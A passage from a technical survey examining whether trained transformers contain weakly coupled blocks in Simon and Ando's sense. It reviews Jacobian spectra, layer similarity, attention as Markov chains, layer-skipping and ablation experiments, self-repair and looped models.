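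Training creates most of this funnel. The effective rank for the whole of OLMo falls about eightfold, from about 326 before training to 42 afterwards, though the limit of 512 may hide part of the fall. Fernando and Guitchounts describe a fall of two orders of magnitude, but that fits only if the 42 is compared with the effective rank of the untrained network's last layer, which is about 4,006.

A low effective rank is weaker evidence than it looks for the contraction that a block needs, because it shows only that a few directions come to dominate the rest. For example, if a network multiplies changes in seven directions by 1,000 and leaves changes in the other 4,089 directions at their original size, its effective rank is 7.1 even though nothing has shrunk.

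Simon and Ando's theorem also concerns relative size, since it requires the leading patterns to outgrow or outlast the others. If we treat the whole residual stream at one position as a single block, the Llama result suggests about seven aggregate variables. But we can't infer from it whether those seven directions correspond to anything in a high-level causal model.

The funnel also depends on a change passing through many layers. A change made just before the last layer passes through only that layer, where hundreds of directions still matter, so the funnel helps little with late interventions.

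### Why the eigenvalues mislead

Fernando and Guitchounts then tested whether the layers' eigenvalues explain the funnel. They wrote each layer's Jacobian in its *Schur form*,

$$J_l = Q_l\,(\Lambda_l + N_l)\,Q_l^{*},$$

where $Q_l$ is a set of perpendicular directions, $\Lambda_l$ is diagonal and holds the eigenvalues, and $N_l$ has entries only above the diagonal. $N_l$ is the non-normal part. It carries influence from some directions to others, and changing its size leaves the eigenvalues alone.

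The matrix $A$ from the discussion of depth as time is already in this form, with 0.5 twice on the diagonal and 2 in the corner. It stretches changes in one direction by a factor of 2.12, shrinks those in another to 12% of their length, and has an effective rank of 1.02. Replacing the 2 with 0 leaves the eigenvalues the same, but the matrix then halves every change and has an effective rank of 2.

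Fernando and Guitchounts did the same to every layer's Jacobian and recomputed the effective rank of the whole product. They changed only the matrices, not the networks themselves:

| Model | Non-normal part removed | Intact | Non-normal part doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

(The intact figures for Llama and OLMo differ slightly from the earlier ones because they come from a separate calculation.)

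Checking Simon and Ando's conditions using each layer's eigenvalues would give the same answer in all three columns, although the number of dominant directions in Llama varies from 2.5 to 45. The size of the non-normal part doesn't explain the funnel either. Llama's effective rank rose to 216 when Fernando and Guitchounts replaced that part with random numbers of the same total size.

They also report that about 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, each of which means the layer rotates a pair of directions while stretching or shrinking them. They interpret this as a sign that trained transformers route information through rotations. The percentage alone is not evidence of learned rotation, because a random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so about 99% of its eigenvalues are complex too.

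Averaging limits how far these results apply to a real forward pass, because the eigenvalues and Schur forms come from the mean Jacobians over the 1,000 passages. If a layer doubles one direction and halves another for half the passages, and does the reverse for the rest, its mean Jacobian multiplies both directions by 1.25, so the mean shows no funnel even though the Jacobian for each passage has one.

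The other choice was to pass each vector through the layer as if it were the only token in the text. All of a lone token's attention weight falls on itself. In a real passage that share might be 5%, so the isolated layer would exaggerate the direct effect of the token's own value vector by a factor of 20. These Jacobians also contain no influence between token positions, so they cannot be used to test whether positions form weakly linked blocks.

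### An aggregate matrix for groups of coordinates

The same study contains perhaps the closest published counterpart to Simon and Ando's aggregate matrix for a trained transformer. Its blocks are groups of residual-stream coordinates, which Fernando and Guitchounts call communities. They computed how strongly each pair of coordinates correlates across the 1,000 passages, linked each coordinate to the 20 it correlates with most strongly, and ran a community-detection algorithm on the resulting graph. The algorithm found between 6 and 87 communities per layer.

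They then reduced each layer's Jacobian to one number for each pair of communities:

$$K_{IJ} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_I n_J}} \sum_{i \in I}\sum_{j \in J} J_{ij},$$

where $n_I$ and $n_J$ are the numbers of coordinates in the two communities. Apart from a scaling factor, this is Simon and Ando's $\bar p_{IJ}$ with equal weights $v_j = 1/n_J$. Simon and Ando derive the weights from the proportions into which each block settles, whereas $K$ assumes that every coordinate in a community counts equally. The communities also change gradually with depth, so the matrices for successive layers describe different blocks.

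To test the communities, Fernando and Guitchounts measured how much of the Jacobian's squared size $K$ captures, and compared this with 100 random groupings of the same sizes. $K$ captured significantly more with the real communities. But the advantage was largest in untrained OLMo, where it appeared in all 32 layers, with a median of 19.2 standard deviations. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the advantage comes partly from the architecture, and warn against treating communities as learned without comparing them with those in an untrained network.

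The skip connection, which passes the old vector on unchanged, may be enough to produce this result. If a layer does nothing and the same 20 equal communities appear before and after it, then $J$ is the identity and $K$ captures 20/4,096 of the Jacobian's squared size, or about 0.5%. Random groupings drawn separately for the input and the output capture about 0.03%. The communities capture much more than the random groupings even though the layer computes nothing and $K$ misses 99.5% of the Jacobian. Untrained OLMo is close to this case, because most of its layers barely change the vector.

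Weak coupling requires the entries of $J$ between communities to be small compared with those within them, which is a different test from beating random groupings. Fernando and Guitchounts don't report the ratio of between-community to within-community entries. They did compare boundary coordinates, whose links spread most evenly across communities, with coordinates whose links stay mostly within one community. In trained OLMo, 24 of 32 layers amplified the boundary coordinates more, compared with none before training. In Llama, 16 of 32 layers did. These results are evidence against weak coupling, at least in these two models, because communities are less likely to be weakly linked if the coordinates connecting them have the most influence.

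The differences are modest, with a median of about a quarter of a standard deviation in OLMo, and they depend on the algorithm used to find communities. With three other algorithms, the effect appeared in only 4 to 12 of trained OLMo's layers. In Gemma, 13 of 42 layers amplified the boundary coordinates less, and only 4 amplified them more. Useful blocks also may not consist of whole coordinates, since the directions in a subspace can combine all of them.

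### Whether successive layers resemble one another

Simon and Ando's theorem assumes that every step applies the same matrix. *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) offers evidence that training moves transformers closer to this condition. The paper uses "coupling" to mean similarity between layers, not $\varepsilon$, the strength of the links between blocks of variables.

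They leave out the skip connection and write each layer's Jacobian as $U_l S_l V_l^{\top}$. The columns of $V_l$ are the input directions to which the layer responds, the columns of $U_l$ are the output directions in which it writes, and $S_l$ holds the singular values. They then check whether another layer's leading directions fit this layer too, by computing

$$U_{l'}^{\top}\, J_l\, V_{l'}.$$

If layers $l$ and $l'$ use the same directions, the result is nearly diagonal. This pattern appeared in many trained language models but not in untrained ones. In Pythia 12B, it grew stronger during training, especially between neighbouring layers. Models with more coupling also did better on benchmarks, with an $R^2$ of 0.80.

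Fernando and Guitchounts seem to find the opposite, concluding that neighbouring layers are largely uncoupled. They compared the 64 leading output directions of each layer with the 64 leading input directions of the next. In Llama, the average overlap was 0.016, exactly the value expected by chance, and leaving out the skip connection raised it only to 0.019.

| | Aubry and colleagues | Fernando and Guitchounts |
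|---|---|---|
| Directions compared | Outputs with outputs, inputs with inputs | Outputs of one layer with inputs of the next |
| Jacobians | Separate for each prompt, with the full context | Averaged over passages, with one token as context |
| Skip connection | Left out | Included, then left out |
| Result in trained models | Directions align across layers | Overlap at or near chance in most cases |

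The two results can both be true. Let two layers have the same Jacobian without the skip connection,

$$J_1 = J_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

If two layers both read the first coordinate and write to the second, their input directions match and so do their output directions. Aubry and colleagues would therefore find complete coupling. But neither layer reads what the other writes, so the overlap that Fernando and Guitchounts measure would be zero.

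In interpreting their results, Aubry and colleagues assume that each layer's input and output directions are also the same, so that $J_l \approx U S U^{\top}$. The layers would then read what earlier layers wrote, and the overlap with the next layer would be close to 1. This assumption conflicts with Fernando and Guitchounts's finding that, without the skip connection, the overlap between a Llama layer's own input and output directions stays below about 0.20. Aubry and colleagues define a matrix that could test their assumption but report no results for it.

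OLMo is a partial exception. Without the skip connection, its overlap between neighbouring layers is 3.8 times chance after training, with values of 0.09 to 0.15 in layers 6 to 14. The Schur calculations are consistent with this. Giving each layer a random set of directions $Q_l$ raised OLMo's effective rank from 55.5 to 305, but Llama's only from 7.1 to 16.5. The funnel in OLMo therefore depends much more than Llama's on how the layers' directions are oriented relative to one another.

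If the assumption held and the singular values were the same in every layer, a transformer would come very close to Simon and Ando's system. A pattern with singular value $s$ would grow by a factor of $(1+s)^L$ over $L$ layers. No pattern could shrink, because singular values are never negative, but slow-growing patterns would become small relative to fast-growing ones. Over 32 layers, a pattern with $s = 0.2$ grows 342-fold and one with $s = 0.05$ grows less than 5-fold. If they start at the same size, the slower one ends at 1.4% of the size of the faster one.

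Aubry and colleagues found that the residual stream vector grows roughly exponentially across layers in most of the trained models they studied. Since a transformer rescales this vector before each part uses it, a difference that stays the same size has less and less effect on later layers. This could serve the same purpose as contraction, but only for differences that grow more slowly than the vector. Aubry and colleagues also suggest that the similarity between layers could explain why deleting or merging some of them does little harm.

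### Token groups in attention matrices

The attention matrix directly gives the links between token positions. Its entries are never negative and each row adds up to 1, so it is a table of transition probabilities. Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, imagine a marker that jumps from token to token with those probabilities.

If the tokens form nearly separate groups, the marker stays in one group for a long time, and the matrix has a second eigenvalue close to 1. The four-state example has eigenvalues of 1, 0.981, 0.400 and 0.379, and the gap between 0.981 and 0.400 shows that there are two blocks.

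Erel and colleagues studied models that classify and generate images, in which the tokens are small patches of a picture. In one attention head of the image model DINOv1, the second eigenvalue was 0.44 for a real picture and 0.16 for random pixels. The real picture therefore has more group structure, but weak coupling would give a value close to 1. If two equal groups each send a share $\varepsilon$ of their attention to the other, the second eigenvalue is $1 - 2\varepsilon$, so 0.44 corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.28$.

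The groups are still useful for finding objects. Erel and colleagues used the attention matrices of FLUX, an image generator, to separate objects from their backgrounds in 4,276 pictures. The mean average precision was 87.2 when they followed the marker for one jump (which they call a bounce), 94.3 for two jumps, and 89.8 for three. It fell at the third jump because attention began to gather on the background. Giving more weight to heads with a larger second eigenvalue made almost no difference (94.29 against 94.28).

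Repeated bounces use the same attention matrix each time, but each layer has its own. Erel and colleagues note that multiplying the matrices of successive layers corresponds to a Markov chain whose probabilities change with time. Groups that persist under one matrix may break up under the next. The attention matrix also leaves out the skip connection and the value matrix.

The eigenvalue test works even less well for language models with causal masking. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (Li and Yao, 2026) states that the eigenvalues of a causal attention matrix are its diagonal entries, because everything above the diagonal is zero. Each eigenvalue is therefore the attention that one token gives itself. If every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, there are no groups, yet the eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The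 second eigenvalue is larger than the 0.44 from the real picture.

*Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) uses a measure that works with causal masking. For a text cut into an earlier and a later part, the *conductance* is the attention that crosses the cut divided by the total attention attached to the side that has less. When causal attention is spread evenly, the conductance is at least 1/5 for texts of any length. It is below 1/5 in 18% to 19% of heads in GPT-2, 45% to 63% in Pythia-160M and 80% to 82% in the decoder of Flan-T5.

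Conductance ignores the direction of links. Dahlem and colleagues prove that measures of this kind do not change when the direction of all attention is reversed. This does not matter when one group comes entirely before the other, because the mask already fixes the direction. But if one group occupies positions 1 and 4 and another occupies 2 and 3, each can influence the other, and conductance cannot distinguish links that are weak in both directions from Ando and Fisher's one-way case.

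A limit of one fifth is also generous for weak coupling, and the figures are for single heads. Each layer of GPT-2 adds up the outputs of 12 heads, so one head that connects two parts of a text can link them strongly even if the other 11 do not.

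## Experiments that intervene on layers, subspaces and token positions

A causal abstraction of a network has to predict what happens when someone removes a part or changes its value. Experiments that make these changes in a running network are therefore more direct evidence about its blocks than weights, derivatives and attention patterns, which can show which parts are linked. Researchers have run these experiments on layers, token positions and subspaces of the residual stream.

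### Skipping a layer

Csordás and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths questions. They ran each prompt once normally and once with layer $s$ skipped, so that the vectors entering layer $s$ went unchanged to the next layer. With $\bar h$ for the second run, they computed this ratio for every later layer $l$:

$$\frac{\|(h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\|}{\|h_{l+1}-h_l\|}.$$

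The difference $h_{l+1}-h_l$ is what layer $l$ adds to the residual stream. The ratio is 0 if layer $l$ adds the same vector with or without layer $s$, and 1 if the change in that vector is as large as the vector layer $l$ usually adds.

They kept the largest value over all tokens and prompts, because the model might need some late layers only rarely. This makes the test for weak coupling strict. If skipping a layer changes a later layer's contribution by 100% at one token in a thousand and by 1% everywhere else, the average change is about 1.1% but the maximum is 100%. The coupling strength $\varepsilon$ is also a maximum, so the two match. The ratio also tends to overstate influence, since a layer that adds almost nothing at some token gets a high value from a tiny change. But ten prompts may not include a token where one layer strongly affects another, so the true maximum could be higher.

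Skipping a layer in the first half affected the later layers a lot, while skipping one in the second half affected them little but changed the output probabilities about as much. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers do important but mostly independent work, refining the prediction from information already in the residual stream. Layers in the first half also mostly erase part of what the stream contains, while those in the second half strengthen what is there. From about the middle onwards, the prediction one would get by stopping early moves quickly towards the final one.

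They also tested single links by subtracting one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer without letting the effect spread further. This comes closest to measuring $\varepsilon$, which also concerns a single step. When they looked only at effects on later tokens, a few pairs of layers stood out, some of them far apart. A few strong pairs are enough to make $\varepsilon$ large if every layer is its own block. One could put both layers of a distant pair in the same block, which then wouldn't consist of consecutive layers.

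### A block or a small correction?

Late layers may have weak influence because their contributions are small, whether or not they form blocks. In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of a layer's contribution relative to the residual stream drops sharply around the middle of the network. If a layer adds a vector 3% as long as the stream, skipping it shifts the input of every later layer by only about 3%. A later layer of ordinary sensitivity then changes its own contribution by a few percent, so any sequence of layers with small contributions would look weakly coupled in this test.

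Dividing the effect on later layers by the size of the removed contribution could separate the two explanations. The ratio would be low for a weakly linked block and ordinary for a block that makes a small correction. Csordás and colleagues plot both quantities but not their ratio. Layer Jacobians measure influence per unit of change, but only for very small changes.

The effect on the output probabilities shows that a correction can be small compared with the stream and still matter for the answer. *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (Lawson and Aitchison, 2025) reports a similar result from 12-layer models trained with gates that let a token bypass layers from the middle outwards to save computation. For the same estimated amount of computation, these models predicted text no better than ordinary models with fewer layers. Without pressure to close the gates, training left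 nearly all of them open. The models were small, but the result is a reason not to assume that a layer is dispensable just because other networks work without it.

Weak influence between each pair of layers also doesn't imply weak influence overall. Suppose that skipping any one of 39 late layers changes the last layer's contribution by 5%. Cutting all 39 links could change it by up to 195%, or by about 31% if the effects point in random directions. Errors add up in the same way in the finite-depth decoupling bound.

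Swapping two neighbouring layers tests mutual influence more directly than deleting one. If the layers add $f_1$ and $f_2$, the result in the normal order is

$$h + f_1(h) + f_2\big(h + f_1(h)\big).$$

If neither layer responds to what the other adds, the output is $h + f_1(h) + f_2(h)$ in either order, so swapping the layers changes nothing. But swapping can also change nothing when the layers do respond to each other. If one layer doubles the vector and the other triples it, the result is $6h$ in either order, even though skipping the first layer halves what the second one adds.

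Csordás and colleagues summarise earlier work on such changes. In 2024, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark found that language models tolerate skipping a layer or swapping neighbouring layers, except near the beginning and end of the network. Gromov and colleagues removed half the layers of a model without much loss on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Sun and colleagues also found that models were robust to most changes of this kind. All three groups found that maths was the exception. Skipping a single late layer barely affects the other late layers on GSM8K, but these larger changes hurt performance on it and other maths tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because some of the larger changes also involve earlier layers.

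### Skipping layers for earlier tokens only

To study influence between token positions, Csordás and colleagues picked a random position in the text, skipped a layer only for tokens up to that position, and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network had a large effect, but skipping one in the second half had almost none, except for a few layers at the very top.

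This result is narrower than it sounds, because the intervention removed only what the skipped layer would have written at earlier positions. Later tokens could still attend to those positions in every layer, so they might use what early layers wrote there but not what late layers wrote.

Another of their experiments covers that case. They replaced the vector at one position, after a chosen layer, with an average vector that carries no information about the text, then recorded the largest change in the predicted answer. On an arithmetic question, every token of the question mattered until about the middle of the network and hardly mattered afterwards. The results were less clear for a question that needed two steps of reasoning, but replacing vectors in the second half of the network again had little effect. These results come from individual examples, and erasing one position at a time can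 miss information that the network has copied to several positions.

If the pattern holds more widely, token positions in these models are strongly linked in the first half of the pass and weakly linked in the second. The order is reversed in Simon's building, where rooms behave separately at first and affect one another later. Cutting the links between positions after the middle layer might then cause little error even though nothing has settled. This cut would not help with a high-level variable that the network computes in its early layers by combining several tokens.

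The depth at which positions exchange information varies. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seem not to use each other's outputs from previous positions. Information from earlier tokens starts to arrive at around layer 40 of 64, and a single layer moves most of it.

Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, repeated the test on 26 protein language models from seven families. These transformers treat a protein as a text whose letters are amino acids. Most fill in gaps instead of predicting from left to right, so they have no "later" tokens in the usual sense. For the gap-filling models, the researchers hid 15% of the amino acids, skipped a layer at a random set of positions, and measured the effect at the hidden positions where they had not skipped it.

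In nearly every family, skipping late layers had little effect at the other positions. In the ESM2 family, this was visible at 35 million parameters, clear from 150 million, and stronger still in larger models. The gap-filling models also had a stretch of early layers with little effect. ESM3 was the exception, with its weakest effects mainly in the first half of its layers. Weak influence between positions over part of the depth therefore also occurs outside human language and left-to-right prediction, but its location has to be measured for each model.

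### Double dissociation of subspaces

Neuroscientists speak of a *double dissociation* when damage to one brain region impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for the same pattern in subspaces. They trained a matrix $Q$ that turns a network's state $h$ into three groups of coordinates:

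$$Qh = (z_A,\ z_B,\ z_{\mathrm{res}}).$$

Training makes $z_A$ sufficient for task $A$ and $z_B$ sufficient for task $B$, and $z_{\mathrm{res}}$ holds the rest of the state. One test sets $z_A$ to zero at every time step, maps the state back with $Q^{-1}$, and lets the network continue. A second test does the same with $z_B$.

Let $\Delta_1^{\mathrm{sel}}$ and $\Delta_2^{\mathrm{sel}}$ be the drops in accuracy on the tasks that the two removals should damage, and $\Delta_1^{\mathrm{col}}$ and $\Delta_2^{\mathrm{col}}$ the drops on the tasks that they should spare. The *double dissociation index* is

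$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\big(\min(\Delta_1^{\mathrm{sel}}, \Delta_2^{\mathrm{sel}}) - \max(\Delta_1^{\mathrm{col}}, \Delta_2^{\mathrm{col}}),\ 0\big).$$

The index is the smaller intended drop minus the larger unintended drop, so a split that works in only one direction scores low. If the intended drops are 40 and 35 percentage points and the unintended drops are 5 and 8, the index is 0.35 − 0.08 = 0.27.

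The experiments allowed three kinds of matrix. The most restricted kind only sorts neurons into groups, the next rotates the coordinates, and the most general can be any invertible matrix within a limit on how unevenly it stretches space.

In one experiment, a recurrent network with 256 neurons received simultaneous noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a cue indicated which to report. Sorting neurons and rotating coordinates both gave an index near zero. General linear maps, with 15 dimensions for each subspace, gave an average of 0.277 over ten networks. Removing the motion subspace reduced accuracy on motion from about 87% to roughly chance, but reduced accuracy on colour by less than 4%. Because guessing is right 50% of the time, the index can reach only about 0.37, so 0.277 is a fairly strong separation.

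Rotations did better in networks that had learned 11 tasks. In networks with the tanh activation function, the index for two tasks with no shared computation was 0 for single neurons, 0.37 for rotations and 0.47 for general maps. When two tasks shared computation, the index never exceeded 0.052, even for the best general map.

General maps have so much freedom that these successes could be cheap. Take the linear system

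$$x_{t+1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.8\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix} x_t,$$

in which the second variable strongly affects the first. If we measure the state along the eigenvectors $(1, 0)$ and $(-2, 1)$ instead, the two new variables don't affect each other at all. Any linear system with distinct roots comes apart like this, and $\varepsilon$ falls to zero because of the choice of coordinates. No rotation achieves it here, since the eigenvectors aren't perpendicular.

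Saha and colleagues tested whether the freedom to choose a map could alone explain their result. On the motion and colour task, random maps that stretched space exactly as much as the learned ones had an average index of 0.0009. Maps trained on shuffled answers had an index of 0.010, compared with 0.261 for the properly trained maps in the same comparison. The separation therefore depends on particular directions in the network.

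The index still doesn't measure $\varepsilon$, because it reflects only changes that turn a right answer into a wrong one. The motion subspace could shift the colour subspace noticeably without reducing accuracy. A recurrent network is also more like Simon and Ando's system than a transformer is, because it applies the same weights at every time step.

For language models, Saha and colleagues tested only which sentences lie close together in each of two subspaces. A sentence's nearest neighbours tended to share its grammar in one subspace and its meaning in the other. This shows that the two kinds of information can be separated, but not that the model uses them separately. The distinction matters because in their own recurrent networks, a single direction predicted the strength of the motion evidence well, with an $R^2$ of 0.77, yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percent.

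### Subspaces found without a hypothesis

In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) intervene on language models. They divide the residual stream into subspaces without first proposing a high-level variable. Their method rotates the stream so that, within each subspace, every vector lies as close as possible to its nearest neighbour. The vectors bunch together along a few directions when a subspace holds one variable, such as the previous word, and spread out when it mixes parts of several variables. The method merges pairs of subspaces that remain strongly dependent on each other.

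One experiment on GPT-2 small replaced one subspace at a time with its value from an input that differed in one respect, such as the previous word. If a single subspace holds that information, nearly all of the effect should come from replacing it. The experiment measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when the effect is spread evenly over the subspaces and close to 1 when one subspace accounts for nearly all of it.

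The average over five tests was 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation and 0.56 for the best alternative method. Huang and Hahn consider anything above 0.6 satisfactory. Individual scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.90, and the average comes from the settings that did best on these tests.

They then gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a text falsely stating that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed by a sentence for it to complete with the prize's field. The model could copy "Literature" from the text or recall "Physics" from its training. Across more than 500 such prompts, it normally copied about 60% of the time.

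Huang and Hahn took replacement values from a run with an invented name in both places, so the model had nothing to recall about it. When they put these values into one 256-dimensional subspace, the model copied every time. Using the invented name only in the false statement prevents copying, but values from such a run had no effect in that subspace. A different subspace, of 64 dimensions, affected only copying. These results resemble a double dissociation, and they were found in a pretrained language model with values that the model itself produces. The detailed mechanism behind either behaviour is unknown, so it isn't clear what else the two subspaces do.

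Their method looks for statistically independent subspaces, which need not be weakly linked. In the addition network, $x$ and $y$ can be independent of each other in the inputs even though a later layer adds them. The method finds a separate partition at each layer, so we would need to know how strongly each subspace at one layer affects each subspace at the next. Huang and Hahn suggest estimating this from the weights in future work. They also search only over rotations, and this search found nothing in the motion and colour networks.

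### A contract for splitting a classifier

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, set pass marks in advance. They split a classifier into one part per class, each of which is a copy of the network with some of its neurons removed. Each part scores its own class, and the highest score wins. With $S_k$ for the set of neurons that part $k$ keeps and $S$ for all of them, the network passes the contract if

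$$\Pr[\text{split and original disagree} \mid \text{input near a decision boundary}] \le 0.1,$$

$$\frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i \cup S_j|} \le 0.5 \ \text{ for every pair}, \qquad \frac{|S_k|}{|S|} \le 0.7 \ \text{ for every part}.$$

Inputs counted as "near a decision boundary" if they were among the 20% on which the original network had the smallest margin between its top two classes. Low disagreement alone would be too weak a test, because 14 nearly identical copies of the whole network would pass it. One pruning method reduced disagreement to 0.0097 by producing such near-copies, with an overlap of 0.994.

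They tested a small version of BERT, a language model from 2018, on two text-sorting tasks. DBPedia-14 has 14 topics and AG News has four:

| Condition | Limit | DBPedia-14 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement near boundaries, including sampling margin | at most 0.10 | 0.064 | 0.247 |
| Largest overlap between two parts | at most 0.50 | 0.363 | 0.395 |
| Smallest share of neurons removed | at least 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

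Two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, also failed because of disagreement. Lee and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the architecture and that language transformers can be decomposed. One success in two attempts with the same language model is weak evidence for these conclusions.

The split tests decoupling error directly, since the 14 parts run without passing anything to each other. But each part keeps half the neurons, so an average neuron belongs to seven of the 14, and the parts are not blocks in the usual sense. Two random halves of a network have an overlap of 1/3, only slightly below the 0.363 in the table. The result shows that half the neurons are enough to recognise each topic, and that different topics can use different halves. It gives little evidence about whether any neurons are weakly linked to the others in the original network.

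### Self-repair

The main objection to experiments that remove part of a network is that later parts may compensate. Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to the score of the right answer. When we remove it, a later layer adds 1.4 more than usual, so the final score falls by only 0.6. Someone who looks only at the output would conclude that the attention layer matters little, even though it has a strong effect on the later layer.

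McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that later layers partly compensate when one layer is removed from a 7-billion-parameter language model in the Chinchilla family. They tested this on 1,209 prompts about facts, removing a layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the right answer. Late MLP layers normally lower the score of the leading answer, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that supported that answer was removed. For layers in the middle of the network, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss.

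McGrath and colleagues nevertheless call the layers "relatively loosely coupled", because removing one affected only a small number of later layers. Simon and Ando's condition concerns the strength of links, not their number, so a layer that strongly affects a single later layer is not weakly linked to it.

Self-repair is a serious problem for results based on accuracy or the final answer, including the tolerance of deleted layers and the small unintended drops in the double dissociation index. It affects the layer-skipping test less, because that test measures the later layers' contributions and so counts compensation as influence. The test could still miss some compensation. For example, if a layer's contribution has length 10 and its component in the direction of the right answer grows from 0.5 to 1.5, the contribution changes by only 10%, although its support for the answer triples.

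Single attention heads also compensate for one another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports this in many later layers of several models, on ordinary text as well as special tasks, but finds the compensation incomplete and noisy. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines eight heads in GPT-2 small that earlier work had identified as backups. Removing heads one at a time barely distinguishes the backups from other heads, scoring 0.60 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The score is 0.94 once the three main heads are gone. So a search for weak links that removes one part at a time can overlook parts that become important only when others are also removed.

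Researchers can avoid compensation by measuring the *direct effect* of one part, which means changing that part while holding all the others at their normal values. In the example above, the direct effect is the full 2. But holding the other parts fixed excludes the influence on later layers that $\varepsilon$ measures. Researchers can learn about that influence from the gap between the direct and total effects, or by testing one link at a time, as Csordás and colleagues did.

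Setting a vector to zero can put the network in a state that it never normally reaches, so the later layers' response might be an artifact of that state. Resampling reduces this risk by replacing the vector with values from a real input, the same kind of swap as an interchange intervention. It doesn't prevent self-repair, which McGrath and colleagues found with resampling. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also reports some compensation in Pythia-410M when important heads stay active but have their weights rounded to 4 bits.

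Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like repair is an ordinary link that was there all along. They studied four language models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the difference between the two verdicts. Ahmad and colleagues paired each statement with one of the opposite truth value and varied the neurons' signal by a dose $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ a neuron has its normal value, at $-1$ it has the value from the opposite statement, and at 0 it is halfway between. The contribution of a later part $r$ to the verdict was close to a straight line:

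$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda.$$

Suppose that $\mathrm{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1.5$. The later part then contributes −1 in the normal run and 0.5 at $\lambda = 0$. The part follows the same rule throughout, and its opposition weakens along with the signal, but an experiment with only those two points would suggest that a backup has switched on.

Of the 81 later parts tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at doses in between, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. However, backup heads may not all be so simple. In GPT-2 small, three of the ten heads that the method could reach did not follow the rule.

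The same analysis shows that zeroing can be misleading. If a neuron has the value 2.5 on a true statement and 3.5 on its false partner, the midpoint is 3, so setting the neuron to zero corresponds to a dose of 6 for the true statement. This makes the signal for "true" six times as strong instead of removing it. Resampling has a milder version of the problem because the dose depends on which input supplies the replacement.

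The slope $\gamma_r$ is a useful estimate of link strength because it is signed. If two later parts have slopes of 1.5 and −1.5, their responses cancel in the output, although neither link is weak. Ahmad and colleagues tested the rule mainly on this one true-or-false task. They also tried doses down to −7, but they limit their claim to doses between −1 and 1 because the later parts' response levels off below −1.

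## Networks built with weak links or two speeds

When an experiment finds strong links between the chosen blocks of an ordinary network, either the network has no weakly linked blocks or the researchers chose the wrong blocks. Building weakly linked blocks or two speeds into a network removes this doubt. Experiments on such a network can show that the conditions are enough for a coarse description to work, but not that ordinary training produces them.

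### One block applied many times

A *looped* transformer passes its state through the same layers again and again before it gives an output. For a given input, *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) writes this as

$$h^{(t+1)} = \Phi(h^{(t)}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the repeated block. A *fixed point* is a state $h^\star$ that the block leaves unchanged. Close to a stable fixed point, every loop changes a small deviation $\delta$ by the same Jacobian $J$, so

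$$\delta_t \approx J^{\,t}\,\delta_0.$$

This is Simon and Ando's system with $J$ in place of $P$. The roots are useful again, because some can be nonzero when a state feeds back into itself. Far from a fixed point, though, the Jacobian changes from loop to loop, as it does from layer to layer in an ordinary network.

Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, can run for up to 50 loops, according to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026). *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) plots how the model's state at individual tokens moves from loop to loop. The states of many tokens converge to a fixed point, while others orbit or drift, depending on the context. The training objective did not push the states towards fixed points. The plots show only six directions of a high-dimensional state, so they could miss slow movement in other directions.

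The theory still applies to an orbit in which the state returns to the same point every $p$ loops, because $p$ loops together form one map with a fixed point, and that map also has roots. A drifting state, however, may never stay in a region where a single Jacobian describes its motion.

A network that settles completely doesn't help a causal abstraction, because interventions on its state fade. Suppose each input has just one fixed point, the network receives the input again at every loop, and the slowest root is 0.8. If we replace the state at loop 10 of 50 with the state from another input, only about 0.01% of the change is left at the end, and the network has recomputed its original answer. A useful aggregate variable therefore needs a root close to 1, with the other roots well below it.

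A network can also settle into a state that produces a wrong answer. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) therefore examines convergence and correctness separately, and gives numerical tests for near-fixed points, periodic orbits and chaos.

### A slow module and a fast one

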